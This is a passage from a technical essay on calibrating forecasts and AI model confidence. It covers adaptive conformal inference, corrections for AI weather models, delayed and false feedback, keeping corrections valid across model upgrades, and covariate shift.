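ACI also doesn't guarantee coverage for any subgroup. Suppose an AI system estimates how long programming tasks will take, and 80 percent of the tasks are routine. If its intervals cover 97 percent of routine tasks and 62 percent of unusual ones, overall coverage is 90 percent and ACI has nothing to correct. A developer who can identify the unusual tasks can run a separate ACI for them, though it will adapt more slowly because it updates on only a fifth of the cases.

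Finally, ACI reacts the same way to a miss of 0.1 degrees as to one of 10, and it does not correct bias. If forecasts are 3 degrees too cold, the symmetric version widens the interval on both sides when only the upper bound needs to move. It makes sense to remove the bias first, for example with a decaying average, and then run ACI on the corrected forecasts.

### Conformal correction of three AI weather models

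Asch and colleagues, who found that most raw intervals were too narrow, applied ACI to GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of AIFS. GenCast and AIFS-ENS are fully learned, while NeuralGCM combines a physics-based core with learned components. The ensembles had 25 to 56 members and forecast temperature near the ground and 12-hour precipitation across the globe.

Asch and colleagues used forecasts from 2021 as the first calibration data and ran the test on 2022 to 2024. They made a separate adjustment for each combination of grid point, variable, lead time and coverage level. Like Gibbs and Candès, they adjusted in quantiles, because a step of half a degree means something different in the tropics than in Siberia.

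For five-day forecasts at the 90 percent level, average coverage after correction came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month. These figures are presumably averages over many grid points, since one miss in 30 forecasts at a single grid point changes coverage by more than 3 points. The correction also worked at other coverage levels and for lead times from 1 to 15 days. It narrowed intervals that were too wide, such as some of NeuralGCM's for precipitation.

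ACI's wider intervals brought the stated coverage into line with the observed coverage. The CRPS hardly changed, so the forecasts were neither worse overall nor much more accurate.

EMOS fell short of the target, but the comparison with ACI is somewhat unfair to it. Asch and colleagues fitted EMOS on the latest 30 days, while ACI used a year of past errors. They had daily forecasts from GenCast but only two a week from AIFS-ENS, so 30 days of AIFS-ENS forecasts would supply about nine cases for fitting the four temperature coefficients at each grid point. Multi-year training improved EMOS in the study by Lang and colleagues, and it might have narrowed the gap here. The evaluation also favoured ACI because it focused on coverage, which ACI targets directly, whereas EMOS minimises the CRPS.

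The study defined extremes as values above the 95th percentile for the place and date. All three raw models covered extremes less often than ordinary weather. Correction raised average coverage of extremes in every case, but coverage of temperature extremes remained below the target and coverage of precipitation extremes improved only marginally. The guarantee does not apply to extremes because they are a subgroup. A later section explains more generally why correction often misses them.

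The correction could not bring coverage down to the target over Antarctica, where NeuralGCM often correctly forecast no precipitation. Both ends of the interval were then already at zero, so only an empty interval could have lowered coverage. Adjusting each grid point separately also breaks the links between neighbouring points, so the corrected intervals cannot be used to estimate how likely it is that a whole region will be hot at once. AIFS-ENS had been tuned on data that included 2021 to 2023, so most of its test period was not entirely new data.

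### Outcomes that arrive late

The error of a five-day forecast can't be measured until five days later. Asch and colleagues therefore change the padding only when an outcome arrives, and they proved that the long-run guarantee still holds. A delay of τ forecasts adds at most τ/T to the bound on the gap, where T is the number of forecasts. For a five-day delay and 1,000 daily forecasts, that is 0.5 percentage points.

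In the short run, a delay can make the rule overshoot. Suppose the weather changes so that every interval misses unless its padding is at least 0.9 degrees. With a step size of 0.5 and no delay, two misses raise the padding to 0.9. With a five-day delay, the padding stays at zero for the first five forecasts. It then rises by 0.45 a day and reaches 0.9 on day 7, but the outcomes of earlier forecasts are still arriving. Six forecasts miss, so the padding climbs to 2.7 degrees, three times what is needed. Each hit lowers it by 0.05 degrees, so it takes 36 hits to return to 0.9.

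*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version that avoids the pile-up. For daily five-day forecasts, it is equivalent to running five separate copies of ACI in turn, so the forecast issued on day 6 is adjusted using only the outcome of the one issued on day 1. In the example, each copy misses twice and then stops at 0.9 degrees. There is no overshoot, but ten forecasts miss instead of six. The bound on long-run coverage is also looser, because each copy uses only a fifth of the outcomes.

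El Halabi and Brandt also propose a test of whether late feedback is still informative. They divide the delay τ by the errors' memory L, the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37 percent. If each day's error has a correlation of φ with the previous day's, L = −1/ln φ days.

| Day-to-day correlation φ | Memory L (days) | Five-day delay divided by L | Correlation left after five days |
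|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 0.26 | 77% |

The latest known error helps predict the error of today's forecast hardly at all in the first row but a great deal in the second.

They tested the ratio on simulated errors with delays of 1 to 40 steps, scoring intervals by their width plus a penalty for misses. When the errors themselves were correlated, as in the table, results depended far more on the ratio than on the delay. Plotting scores against the ratio instead of the delay reduced the scatter between processes by 79 percent. Recent errors helped ACI when the ratio was well below 1. Near 1 the benefit disappeared, and the best step size dropped sharply, often to the smallest tested.

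The ratio was less useful for other kinds of change. The scatter fell by 46 percent when only the size of the errors was persistent, and by 9 to 27 percent when the errors switched at random between two regimes. A single abrupt change has no memory length. The test therefore suits cases where errors drift in and out gradually and the record is long enough to estimate φ.

Outcomes can take much longer to arrive for AI outputs than for weather forecasts. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, mention medical outcomes that emerge only at follow-up, answers that need slow human annotation, and purchases made up to a month after someone sees an advertisement. They add that a team often cannot follow every pending case, so some outcomes are lost.

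Their method follows a random selection of cases and gives more weight to each outcome it receives, much as Corbin and colleagues did with withheld laboratory alerts. A team needs to follow only a few cases at once. Ignoring constants, the number grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the number of predictions and the longest delay. With 10,000 predictions and a longest delay of 100, following about five cases at a time gives the same rate of convergence as following all 101 that could be pending. In tests with simulated delays on question answering and tumour images, the average loss came close to its target.

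Outcomes that arrive early can also be unrepresentative. Suppose 10 percent of the people who see an advertisement eventually buy, half of them within a week and the rest within a month. If a developer counts everyone who hasn't bought after a week as a non-buyer, the observed rate will be 5 percent, and an adaptive rule will wrongly lower an accurate prediction of 10 percent to 5 percent. It is safe to wait the full month before counting any case, although the correction then reacts a month late.

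### Choosing the step size

With a larger step, the intervals recover faster after a change but are less steady when nothing has changed. The table continues the example in which intervals suddenly need 0.9 degrees of padding. Its last two rows give approximate values for stable periods without a delay, assuming normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

| | Step 0.5 degrees | Step 0.1 degrees |
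|---|---|---|
| Misses before recovery, no delay | 2 | 10 |
| Misses before recovery, five-day delay | 6 | 14 |
| Highest padding, five-day delay | 2.7 degrees | 1.26 degrees |
| Typical wandering of the padding | 0.5 degrees | 0.2 degrees |
| Typical range of the true chance of a hit | 84–94% | 88–92% |

With the larger step, the chance that a "90 percent" interval contains the outcome is often not 90 percent, though the average coverage is right. El Halabi and Brandt tested larger steps on independent errors, where there is nothing to learn and the updates only respond to noise. Raising the step size in the original version of ACI from 0.001 to 0.128 made the interval score 7 percent worse, regardless of the delay.

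In their theoretical analysis, Gibbs and Candès found that the best step size grows with the square root of the typical change from one case to the next, so it should double when conditions change four times as fast. Developers rarely know how fast conditions will change, so one option is to run several step sizes side by side and favour whichever has done best lately. If they know the date of a change, they can also restart ACI.

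Another option is to update the past errors. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) describes a method in which the forecasting model keeps learning. After every new outcome, the method recalculates all the stored errors as if the current model had made the old forecasts. Coverage recovered faster after a change, and intervals were up to about 30 percent narrower than with existing methods. The recalculation is practical only for certain kinds of regression, which excludes a large language model, but it would take little computation for the correction. After refitting a temperature or a Platt scaling, a developer can quickly apply the new coefficients to all the archived raw outputs and recompute the errors.

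### False feedback

The coverage guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, but it assumes that the rule receives them correctly. When people report hits and misses, some reports will be wrong, and a few may be dishonest.

ACI drives the reported miss rate to 10 percent, whatever the true rate is. Suppose users notice only half of an AI system's misses and the rest count as hits. The reported rate then reaches 10 percent when the true rate is 20 percent, so monitoring shows 90 percent coverage when the true coverage is 80 percent. Reporting hits as misses has the opposite effect and makes the intervals too wide. If 5 percent of hits are reported as misses, the true miss rate settles at about 5.3 percent. If more than 10 percent of hits are reported as misses, the reported rate stays above 10 percent however wide the intervals are, so ACI keeps widening them.

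Falsely reported misses have an especially large effect, because each one cancels nine genuine hits at a 90 percent target and 99 at a 99 percent target. Someone who wants a competitor's system to look useless could therefore widen its intervals with a modest number of false reports. Smaller steps or a limit on how many reports count from each user would slow such an attack, but neither changes where the rule settles if the false reports continue.

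Independently checking a random sample of cases reveals the problem. If the true miss rate is 20 percent, 200 checked cases will contain about 40 misses instead of the expected 20, a difference far too large to be chance. The developer can then update the correction using only the checked cases, although the correction will adapt more slowly.

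## Keeping the correction valid when the model is upgraded

An adaptive correction adjusts to an upgrade on its own, but slowly. A decaying average with a weight of 0.02 reflects only half of the change after 34 days. Weather services can do better, because they know the date of an upgrade in advance and usually have the new model running before the switch.

### How a better model can make corrected forecasts worse

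In the earlier valley station example, an upgrade cut the model's cold bias from 3 degrees to 1, so the old rule made the corrected forecast 2 degrees too warm. If the upgrade also halves the random error, from 2 degrees to 1, the mean squared errors are as follows.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 13 | 2 |
| With the old correction | 4 | 5 |
| With a refitted correction | 4 | 1 |

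The new model is better in both respects, but people who see only the corrected forecast would conclude that the upgrade failed. They would be better off with the new model's raw output.

A fixed correction increases the error once an upgrade has removed more than half of the bias. For example, if the correction adds 3 degrees and the new bias is below 1.5, the forecast would be more accurate without it. If a developer has to act before measuring the new bias, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 3 degrees, they can add 1.5 and the correction will be off by at most 1.5.

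Upgrades that reduce only random error cause much less trouble. Antolik and Baker, in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples*, expect old equations to keep working satisfactorily after such upgrades. Suppose forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, so a regression halves every predicted departure from the average. If temperatures typically vary by 5 degrees and an upgrade raises the correlation to 0.7, the old equation's typical error falls from 4.3 to 3.7 degrees. Refitting would only bring it down to 3.6.

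An AI model's confidence behaves like the valley forecast. Suppose a model is right on 81 percent of the yes-or-no questions it answers with 95 percent confidence, and the developer corrects this with a temperature of 2. The provider then replaces it with a calibrated model, which is right on 95 percent of such questions. The old temperature still lowers 95 percent to 81, which worsens the Brier score on these answers from 0.048 to 0.067. If the developer sends every answer with a corrected confidence below 90 percent to a human reviewer, an answer from the new model needs a raw confidence of at least 98.8 percent to avoid review, so the upgrade gives reviewers more work when it should have given them less.

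### How much AI models change between versions

Changes of this size are plausible, since raw calibration varied widely even among the similar-sized models that Jin and colleagues tested.

Successive commercial models have also differed in how often they guess, though this is not the same as how confident they say they are. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate was 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92 percent for its predecessor, both at maximum effort. Earlier in the year, the rate had fallen by a similar amount, 38 percentage points, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's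 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

Suppose both OpenAI models know the answer to 570 of 1,000 questions. The older one answers 92 percent of the other 430 wrongly and declines to answer the rest, so 59 percent of its answers are right. The newer one answers only 51 percent of those 430 wrongly, so 72 percent of its answers are right. If a developer used the older model's results to set confidence in each answer at 59 percent, that correction would be 13 points too low for the newer model.

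Some new versions bring a smaller change. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis found that the rate improved only modestly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test, but it still guessed on 86 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Comparisons across longer periods are less certain, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a revised version of the test. But a developer can't assume that a more accurate model guesses less, or that the next version will resemble the last.

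### The US upgrade of 2001

In May 2000 the US weather service introduced new MOS equations for its global model, covering more than 1,000 sites. In *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll describe how they tried to make the equations robust to model changes. They archived the model's output on a fixed grid, so that a finer model grid would not alter the record. They smoothed the predictors and added the long-run frequency of some kinds of weather at each station. They still kept predictors such as the model's temperature 2 metres above the ground, which is closely related to what MOS forecasts but sensitive to upgrades.

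A year later, an upgrade changed how the model treated clouds and placed hurricanes in its starting state, partly to reduce false alarms for tropical storms. From March 2001 the modellers ran the new version alongside the old one and gave the new output to the Meteorological Development Laboratory (MDL), which produces MOS. MDL put it through the existing equations and compared the results with the MOS forecasts it was issuing from the old model. The comparison covered three periods and about 330 stations.

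| Test period | Temperature bias of MOS with the new model | Accuracy of temperature forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | About 2°F colder than with the old model | Worse |
| February 2001 (rerun) | From 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cold | Slightly better overall, worse in Alaska beyond five days |
| 14 April to 15 May 2001 | Too cold | Somewhat worse, mainly for daytime highs |

The March forecasts of rain and cloud were no worse than before, so the problem lay in temperature. MDL's *Impact of May 15, 2001 changes to the AVN/MRF model* (2001) calls the temperature biases "suspiciously bad". When MDL reported them, the modellers found a mistake in how the new version calculated how much sunlight snow reflects. The old equations had worked as a test of the new model because they had been fitted to the normal relation between the model's temperatures and real ones, which the snow error changed.

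The modellers corrected the mistake in the parallel run on 14 April, which also made the March comparison obsolete. They reran February with the corrected version to give MDL a winter month to examine. The new model was again colder, but because MOS had been slightly too warm, the cooling brought the MOS forecasts closer to the observations. In spring, the cooling made forecasts of daytime highs worse, increasing their average error by as much as 0.5°F in the first two weeks of the third test, while forecasts of night-time lows hardly changed.

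The new version went into operation on 16 May anyway. Erickson and colleagues report that removing false hurricane alarms outweighed the concern about temperature. That seems the right choice, because a correction can remove a steady cold bias but not a false hurricane forecast.

MDL then tested which training data would have worked best. The operational warm-season equations were based on data from 1992 to 1999, when the model changed many times. MDL fitted one alternative to data from 1997 to 2000 and another to data from 1999 and 2000 only, the most uniform sample available. It applied all three sets of equations to the new model's output from the third test period. The equations from the two uniform years did worst, while those from 1997 to 2000 were almost as accurate as the operational ones. Although the two-year sample was uniform, it came from a model that had since been replaced.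 The test covered only one month, but the result agrees with what Lang and colleagues found in the plains of central Europe.

### Repairing the predictors

Longer samples did not remove the cold bias, so MDL tried correcting the model's temperatures before they entered the equations:

corrected forecast = forecast − (yesterday's forecast for now − temperature now)

Suppose yesterday's run predicted 8 degrees for noon today at some height above the ground, but the temperature there is now 10. The model was 2 degrees too cold, so today's three-day forecast of 12 degrees becomes 14. MDL refitted the equations on old data corrected this way, then applied them to the new model's output after the same correction. This removes each version's own bias from its temperatures, so a relation learned from one version should hold for the other. The method lies between MOS and perfect prog.

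It depends on three assumptions, which Erickson and colleagues state: the bias appears quickly, stays roughly constant as the forecast runs, and is larger than the random error. The first two looked reasonable. The old and new versions started from nearly identical temperatures, but after 24 hours the new one was colder and stayed colder.

The third matters because a single day's error is a noisy estimate of the bias. In the valley, with a bias of 3 degrees and independent random errors of 2 degrees, subtracting yesterday's error lowers the mean squared error from 13 to 8. Subtracting the true bias would lower it to 4. Subtracting the average error over several weeks would bring it close to 4, but would require several weeks of output from the new model.

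In the spring test, the repaired predictors reduced the cold bias of forecast highs by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest lead time. At most lead times, the forecasts were nearly as accurate as those from the old model. The equations also remained accurate and relatively unbiased from mid-May to the end of August. The benefit shrank at longer lead times, where a one-day error describes the bias less well. The repair also required MDL to leave out the 2-metre temperature, because the archive lacked its starting values.

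A developer could treat some AI predictors similarly, although this is untested. For example, a correction might use answer length as a predictor because the old model's long answers were more often wrong. If the old model averaged 200 words and the new one averages 300, the correction will rate the new model's ordinary answers as more likely to be wrong just because they are longer. If the predictor is the answer's length minus that model's average, an answer of average length scores zero for both models. The developer can measure the new average on a few hundred recent questions without checking whether the answers are correct.

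Doing the same with the model's stated confidence would be a mistake. If the new model is more confident because it is more accurate, subtracting the increase discards a real improvement. Telling justified confidence from overconfidence requires checking the model's answers.

### Freezing the old model

In June 2006 the US weather service replaced its regional model, Eta, with a new one. Antolik and Baker report that MDL had tested the existing equations on the new model for three months beforehand. The average error of temperature forecasts rose by up to 0.5°F, making them as much as 25 percent less accurate at the shortest lead times. Rain probability forecasts worsened by no more than about 5 percent.

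Antolik and Baker attribute the difference to how MDL fits the equations. Each station has its own temperature equation, while the rain equations pool data from many stations and so are less closely tuned to the model's local errors. By the same reasoning, an AI provider's correction fitted to one customer should gain more from a good fit, and lose more when the model is upgraded, than one fitted to all customers together.

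The weather service responded by keeping an interim version of Eta running twice a day, solely to supply the existing MOS equations. This kept the forecasts stable, but it used computing time that could have gone to other models, and forecasters could no longer see the raw output behind the MOS forecasts. They objected, and according to MDL's *Change Log*, new equations replaced the Eta ones on 9 December 2008, after the temporary arrangement had lasted almost two and a half years.

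The AI counterpart is a pinned version. The developer requests a particular dated model from the provider, rather than the newest one, and keeps the correction fitted to it. This works only while the provider offers that version, and users miss the improvements in the new one. Pinning also does nothing about changes in the world, so a pinned language model will go on naming the previous president after a new one takes office.

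Pinning the old version is most useful for giving the developer time to collect outputs from the new one and have a correction ready when the old one is retired. MDL introduced refitted equations when the US global model changed in January 2015, and those for the warm season followed in March.

### Avoiding dependence on the model

Upgrading the weather model can't make perfect prog equations outdated. *Post-Processing at the Meteorological Service of Canada* (Gagnon and Casati, 2016) describes equations that date from 1987 and were fitted to maps of the upper air from 1963 to 1984. In 2016, Canada's weather service still used them to forecast cloud and the probability of rain three to seven days ahead.

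Gagnon and Casati report that perfect prog forecasts, unlike MOS forecasts, stay sharp at every lead time but are less reliable. Perfect prog also needs almost no maintenance. They ask whether it needs too little, given that the developer of the equations had retired some years earlier.

The drawback of perfect prog is that it leaves the forecast model's bias uncorrected. In September 2001, after an upgrade of Canada's regional model, the raw and perfect prog temperature forecasts were both too cold, by similar amounts at most lead times. In the earlier AI example, where a language model extracts symptoms from a doctor's notes, the developer would therefore still have to measure how often each new model extracts them wrongly.

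### Blending old and new data

In that same upgrade, Canada also used a method designed for the purpose. Updateable MOS (UMOS) fits ordinary regressions but can give cases from different model versions different weights. It relies on a convenient property of least squares. The solution given earlier, b = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, needs only the two products HᵀH and Hᵀy, and each is a sum over past cases. The service can therefore store one pair of sums for each model version and combine them:

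b = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂)⁻¹(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂)

Here A is HᵀH, c is Hᵀy, and w is the weight per case, with 1 for the old version and 2 for the new one. The service refits every week, which does not require going back to the individual forecasts.

The system doesn't use cases from the new version until there are at least 30 (35 for rain), because fewer would make the equations unstable. It then gives new cases extra weight and gradually phases out the old ones, until at about 300 new cases it uses only the new ones. For rain, each new case can count as up to 1.6 cases. With 35 new cases at that weight and 500 old ones, the new cases count as 56 and the old ones together count as 244, for a total of 300. The new cases then have 19 percent of the weight, although they are only 6.5 percent of the cases.

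The upgrade of September 2001 was apparently the first time any service had launched a new model together with MOS equations partly based on it. A parallel run of about six weeks had supplied about 35 cases. Over the next three weeks, at about 220 stations, UMOS beat the raw output for temperature, wind and rain. Its 18-hour wind forecasts were in the right speed category 53 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the raw model and 36 percent for perfect prog.

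Its temperatures, however, were slightly too warm. The equations still mostly reflected the old version, whose biases were larger, so they added too much, as in the valley but on a smaller scale. Blending would have worked poorly if the real shift had been as large as in the valley. With 19 percent of the weight on the new version's bias of −1 and 81 percent on the old version's bias of −3, the estimate is −2.6, and the corrected forecast is 1.6 degrees too warm. Blending therefore suits upgrades that change the model moderately.

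Antolik and Baker also got better results from mixed samples. When they had only one cold season of data from the new US model, adding a season from Eta made temperature forecasts more accurate. Including even a small amount of data from the new model removed most of the bias in dew point forecasts. They expect mixing to work if the versions are "substantively similar" and to fail if the models have quite different designs. A new release of the same language model might meet that condition, but a model from another provider almost certainly wouldn't.

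For a Canadian station, 300 cases take about two years to collect because summer and winter have separate equations. The Meteorological Service of Canada's *Chronology of changes to the Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS)* lists seven major versions of the global model between February 2013 and June 2024, or about one every 23 months. The next version is therefore due by the time the equations depend entirely on the current one. In 2016 Gagnon and Casati still listed robustness to frequent model updates among the service's needs.

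The Meteorological Service of Canada has since replaced UMOS with PROGNOS, which it describes as a modernised version of the same system and introduced for the global model on 23 July 2025. PROGNOS covers three times as many Canadian stations and gives hourly forecasts instead of one every three hours (Meteorological Service of Canada, 2025). The service treated replacing the correction as carefully as upgrading the model. Edouard (2025) told users that the old output would remain available while they moved to the new one, and it remained available until 22 October. AI developers should also keep the old correction running during a changeover if other teams have built thresholds on the corrected confidences, because a new correction changes which cases cross a threshold even when the model stays the same.

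### Adding the version as a predictor

Blending shifts all the coefficients from old to new at the same pace. But an upgrade may change some of them a great deal and others hardly at all. Vannitsem and colleagues mention the option of telling the regression which version produced each forecast. For the valley equation with cloud cover, this means fitting

station temperature = a + model temperature − b × cloud cover + c × N,

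where N is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The regression learns the effect of cloud from all the cases, and the new ones only have to determine c. With 40 new days and a long old record, c has a typical error of about 0.3 degrees. In the valley, c would be −2, and the correction would recover in weeks instead of months.

This assumes that the upgrade changed every forecast by the same amount. If it improved forecasts only for clear nights, the equation needs another term, N × cloud cover, and estimating that term requires more new cases.

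Confidence corrections usually need such a term. In the earlier example the old model's log-odds had to be halved, while the new model's were right as they stood. A constant can't make that change, because it would raise the probability of events the model considers unlikely as well as those it considers likely. Platt scaling with a version indicator becomes

corrected log-odds = A + B × raw + N × (C + D × raw).

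In the example, A and C are 0, and B and D are both 0.5. A penalty on C and D would keep the correction close to the old one until there are enough new labels to justify a difference, much as Berta and colleagues kept matrix scaling close to temperature scaling. Applying their method to upgrades is my extension, which they did not test.

### Rerunning the new model on old cases

The most direct remedy is a reforecast, because all the training data then come from the version in use.

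Canada does this continuously for its monthly forecasts. Gagnon and Casati describe a 20-year reforecast with four ensemble members. Combining the runs for five neighbouring weeks gives 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 past forecasts for each time of year. The US and European centres produce hundreds of reforecasts a week.

Reforecasts take computing time that a service could otherwise use for a finer grid or a larger ensemble. How many it should run depends on the purpose. Antolik and Baker consider two or three years of reforecasts enough for most MOS equations, as long as they come from exactly the model version in operation. They suggest running every third or fourth day over a longer period, since neighbouring days have similar weather and add little information. Rare events and forecasts several weeks ahead need longer records.

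Rerunning an AI model on archived questions usually costs much less than rerunning a weather model on past cases. If an answer costs one cent, 2,000 questions cost 20 dollars, and the run may take an hour. By the estimates given earlier, 2,000 questions are far more than are needed to fit a temperature. But the developer has to consider what the archived outcomes refer to.

- If a classifier scores posts for harmfulness, the label belongs to the post, and the developer can use it again immediately.
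- If people judged whether a language model's answers were right, the verdict belongs to the old answer. The new model's answer needs a new verdict, or a reference answer to compare it with.
- If the old output influenced the outcome, as the septic shock score did, the archive shows what happened under the old model. Rerunning can't show what would have happened under the new one.

Questions whose correct answers have changed since also need new reference answers.

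A more serious problem is contamination, where the new model may have been trained on the archived questions and their answers. Suppose the model is right on 80 percent of new questions and assigns 90 percent confidence to every answer. Suppose also that it has memorised 40 percent of the archive and is right on 98 percent of those memorised questions. It is then right on about 87 percent of the whole archive, so the fitted correction lowers its confidence from 90 percent to 87, when it should lower it to 80. Adding more archived questions does not help, because the error is not due to chance.

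AI weather models learn from the archive of past weather, so their reforecasts for the training years will be more accurate than their forecasts in use. Corrections fitted to those reforecasts will be too weak, and intervals too narrow. Physics-based models have little of this problem. Their developers tune them on past cases, but the models cannot memorise the weather on a particular day.

Researchers sometimes test AI models on years that were used to tune them, in order to get more data. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) compared Google's AI models with ECMWF's physics ensemble over Africa, after correcting all of them with the same method. They used forecasts from 2020 onwards, although the final tuning of the AI models had included data up to 2022. This overlap affects three of the six years for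 two of the three AI models. They state that they preferred a larger sample to one without the overlap. The AI models' median advantage was about 5 percent, and the overlap may account for some of it.

The physics model in that comparison also changed. In June 2023 its grid spacing went from about 18 to 9 kilometres, and later upgrades changed its rainfall forecasts. Nath and colleagues expect future studies will have to specify a model's version as well as its name.

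A developer can reduce contamination by using only questions that arose after the new model's training data ends, and by keeping some checked questions private. If the archive has questions from before and after that date, and accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff on questions of similar difficulty, the earlier cases are unsafe for fitting the correction. But a drop does not prove memorisation, since some questions are harder because they concern recent events.

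### Calculating the effect of an upgrade

Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2020), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, looked for a way to update a correction without running the new model at all. They used a form of MOS whose two coefficients depend only on averages and variability:

slope = (standard deviation of outcomes) / (standard deviation of forecasts)

constant = average outcome − slope × average forecast

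Suppose outcomes average 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and the old model's forecasts average 7 with a standard deviation of 6. The correction's slope is then 0.83 and its constant is 4.2. If the new model's forecasts average 9 with a standard deviation of 5.5, the slope should be 0.91 and the constant 1.8. With the old coefficients, the new model's corrected forecasts would average 11.7 degrees, which is 1.7 too warm. So to update the correction, the developer needs only the changes in the forecasts' average and standard deviation.

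Response theory, a branch of physics, estimates how the averages of a system change when something disturbs it slightly. Demaeyer and Vannitsem treat the upgrade as the disturbance and proceed in four steps:

1. Write the upgrade as a small extra term in the old model's equations.
2. Follow the old model's past forecasts and calculate, with a linearised version of the model, how far the extra term would have pushed each one off course.
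3. Average these displacements to estimate the new average and spread.
4. Compute the new coefficients from them.

The test used a highly simplified atmosphere with 20 variables. In the version that served as reality, the friction between two layers of air was 0.10. It was 0.12 in the old model and 0.11 in the new one, so the upgrade halved the error in friction. Even after this small improvement, the old correction failed completely on the new model. For forecasts up to about four days ahead, the coefficients from response theory almost perfectly matched those fitted to the new model's own forecasts. At longer lead times, when the correction was no longer useful anyway, the match worsened because a few past forecasts reacted extremely strongly to the disturbance and dominated the average.

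Demaeyer and Vannitsem report that a simpler alternative worked as well as their own method. In the same simplified atmosphere, 20 reforecasts with the new model were enough to give good coefficients. Their own method also requires a linearised version of the model and a mathematical expression for the upgrade, and nobody has shown that it works in a full weather model.

This approach is even less useful to AI developers. Someone with access to the weights of both versions could in principle estimate how a small change in weights alters the outputs, but running the new version would give the exact answer for about the same effort. Customers of a closed model have no access to the weights, and successive versions may differ far too much for a linear approximation.

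### Parallel runs for AI

The software equivalent of the parallel run is called shadow deployment. Each request goes to both the old and the new model, users see only the old model's answer, and the developer stores both answers. Because the requests are current and come from real users, contamination is less of a concern than in a rerun of the archive.

The developer can compare the raw outputs immediately, then have people check a random sample of the new model's answers. If they check 50 answers a day, the developer can fit a temperature after one day and a cautious matrix scaling after four. Testing should continue after that, because results can change with the season. In the 2001 tests, the colder model improved the forecasts in February but made them worse in spring, so a team that had tested only in February would have approved the old equations. An AI developer should test on both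 weekdays and weekends, and include any type of question that is important but rare.

A shadow run is more limited than a weather model's parallel run because an AI's outputs can affect what happens next, while a forecast doesn't change the weather. In a conversation, users reply to the old model's answers, so after the first answer the new model has to continue a conversation it would have conducted differently. Scores that guide decisions have the same problem, because doctors act on the old model's displayed score and not on the new model's hidden one. For these uses, the developer eventually has to show the new model's outputs to a random share of users.

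Large unexplained differences are worth reporting to the model's developers, as in March 2001. If confidence drops sharply on one type of question, the cause may be a faulty prompt template or a broken data feed, and it would be wrong to fit a correction to the resulting outputs.

### Upgrades that nobody announces

All these remedies assume that the developer knows when the model changes. Weather services publish this information. The Canadian chronology gives the date, and usually the hour, of each change to the global model. Developers can't rely on the version number alone to detect changes, because the service made six changes to how the system takes in observations between October 2024 and June 2025 while the version stayed at 9.0.0.

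A company that hosts an AI model for customers can change it in similar ways. It can edit the hidden instructions that precede each question, add a safety filter, compress the model to save money, or route some requests to a smaller one. Any of these changes could alter the link between confidence and accuracy while the model's name stays the same. Customers can't easily tell how often this happens.

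Developers can still detect many such changes without labels by sending the model the same questions every day. Suppose there are 200 questions, and the model's stated confidence on each varies by about 5 points by chance between runs. The difference between two days' averages then typically varies by 0.5 points, so a change of 2 points would be noticeable immediately. Measuring accuracy to within 0.5 points would take about 6,400 checked answers. The questions should resemble those of real users, and the developer should keep them private so that no later model trains on them.

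If the answers to the fixed questions change, the correction now rests on data from a different system, though it may not have become worse. The developer should then check a batch of answers and treat the date of the change as an upgrade date. If the answers to the fixed questions stay the same while the confidence on users' questions drifts, the model probably hasn't changed, and the drift comes from what people are asking.

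## Adjusting when the inputs or the world change

Accuracy can also drift when the world changes but the model stays the same. The change may affect the mix of inputs (covariate shift), the frequency of outcomes (label shift) or the link between inputs and outcomes (concept shift). A developer can sometimes repair the correction for covariate or label shift without checking new outcomes, but repairing it for concept shift requires checking them.

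### Covariate shift: reweighting past cases

Under covariate shift, the archive holds the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions. The remedy is to count each past case more or less heavily until the proportions match today's:

weight = (share of such inputs now) / (share of such inputs in the archive)

In the valley, the forecast was 5 degrees too cold on clear nights and 1 degree too cold on cloudy ones. Suppose the archive holds 50 nights of each kind, and four nights out of five are now clear. Each clear night gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each cloudy one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average error is 4.2 degrees, which is the right correction for the new winter. The developer had to know how often nights are now clear, but not how warm those nights were.

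Weighting makes the estimate noisier because the estimate then depends more on some cases than on others. The effective number of cases is (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), which is about 74 for these 100 nights. If only 5 of the 100 had been clear, each clear night would have a weight of 16, and the effective number would fall to about 8. Weighting could not help if none of the nights had been clear.

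The method assumes that every kind of input that occurs now also occurs in the archive, and that each kind leads to the same outcomes as before. If both assumptions hold, the expected loss on the weighted archive equals the expected loss on the new inputs (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*). Fitting the correction to the weighted archive is then as good as fitting it to new cases, apart from noise.

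Text has no simple category to count, like cloud cover in weather data, so the usual substitute is a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an archived question an 80 percent chance of being new, that question resembles the new ones and gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

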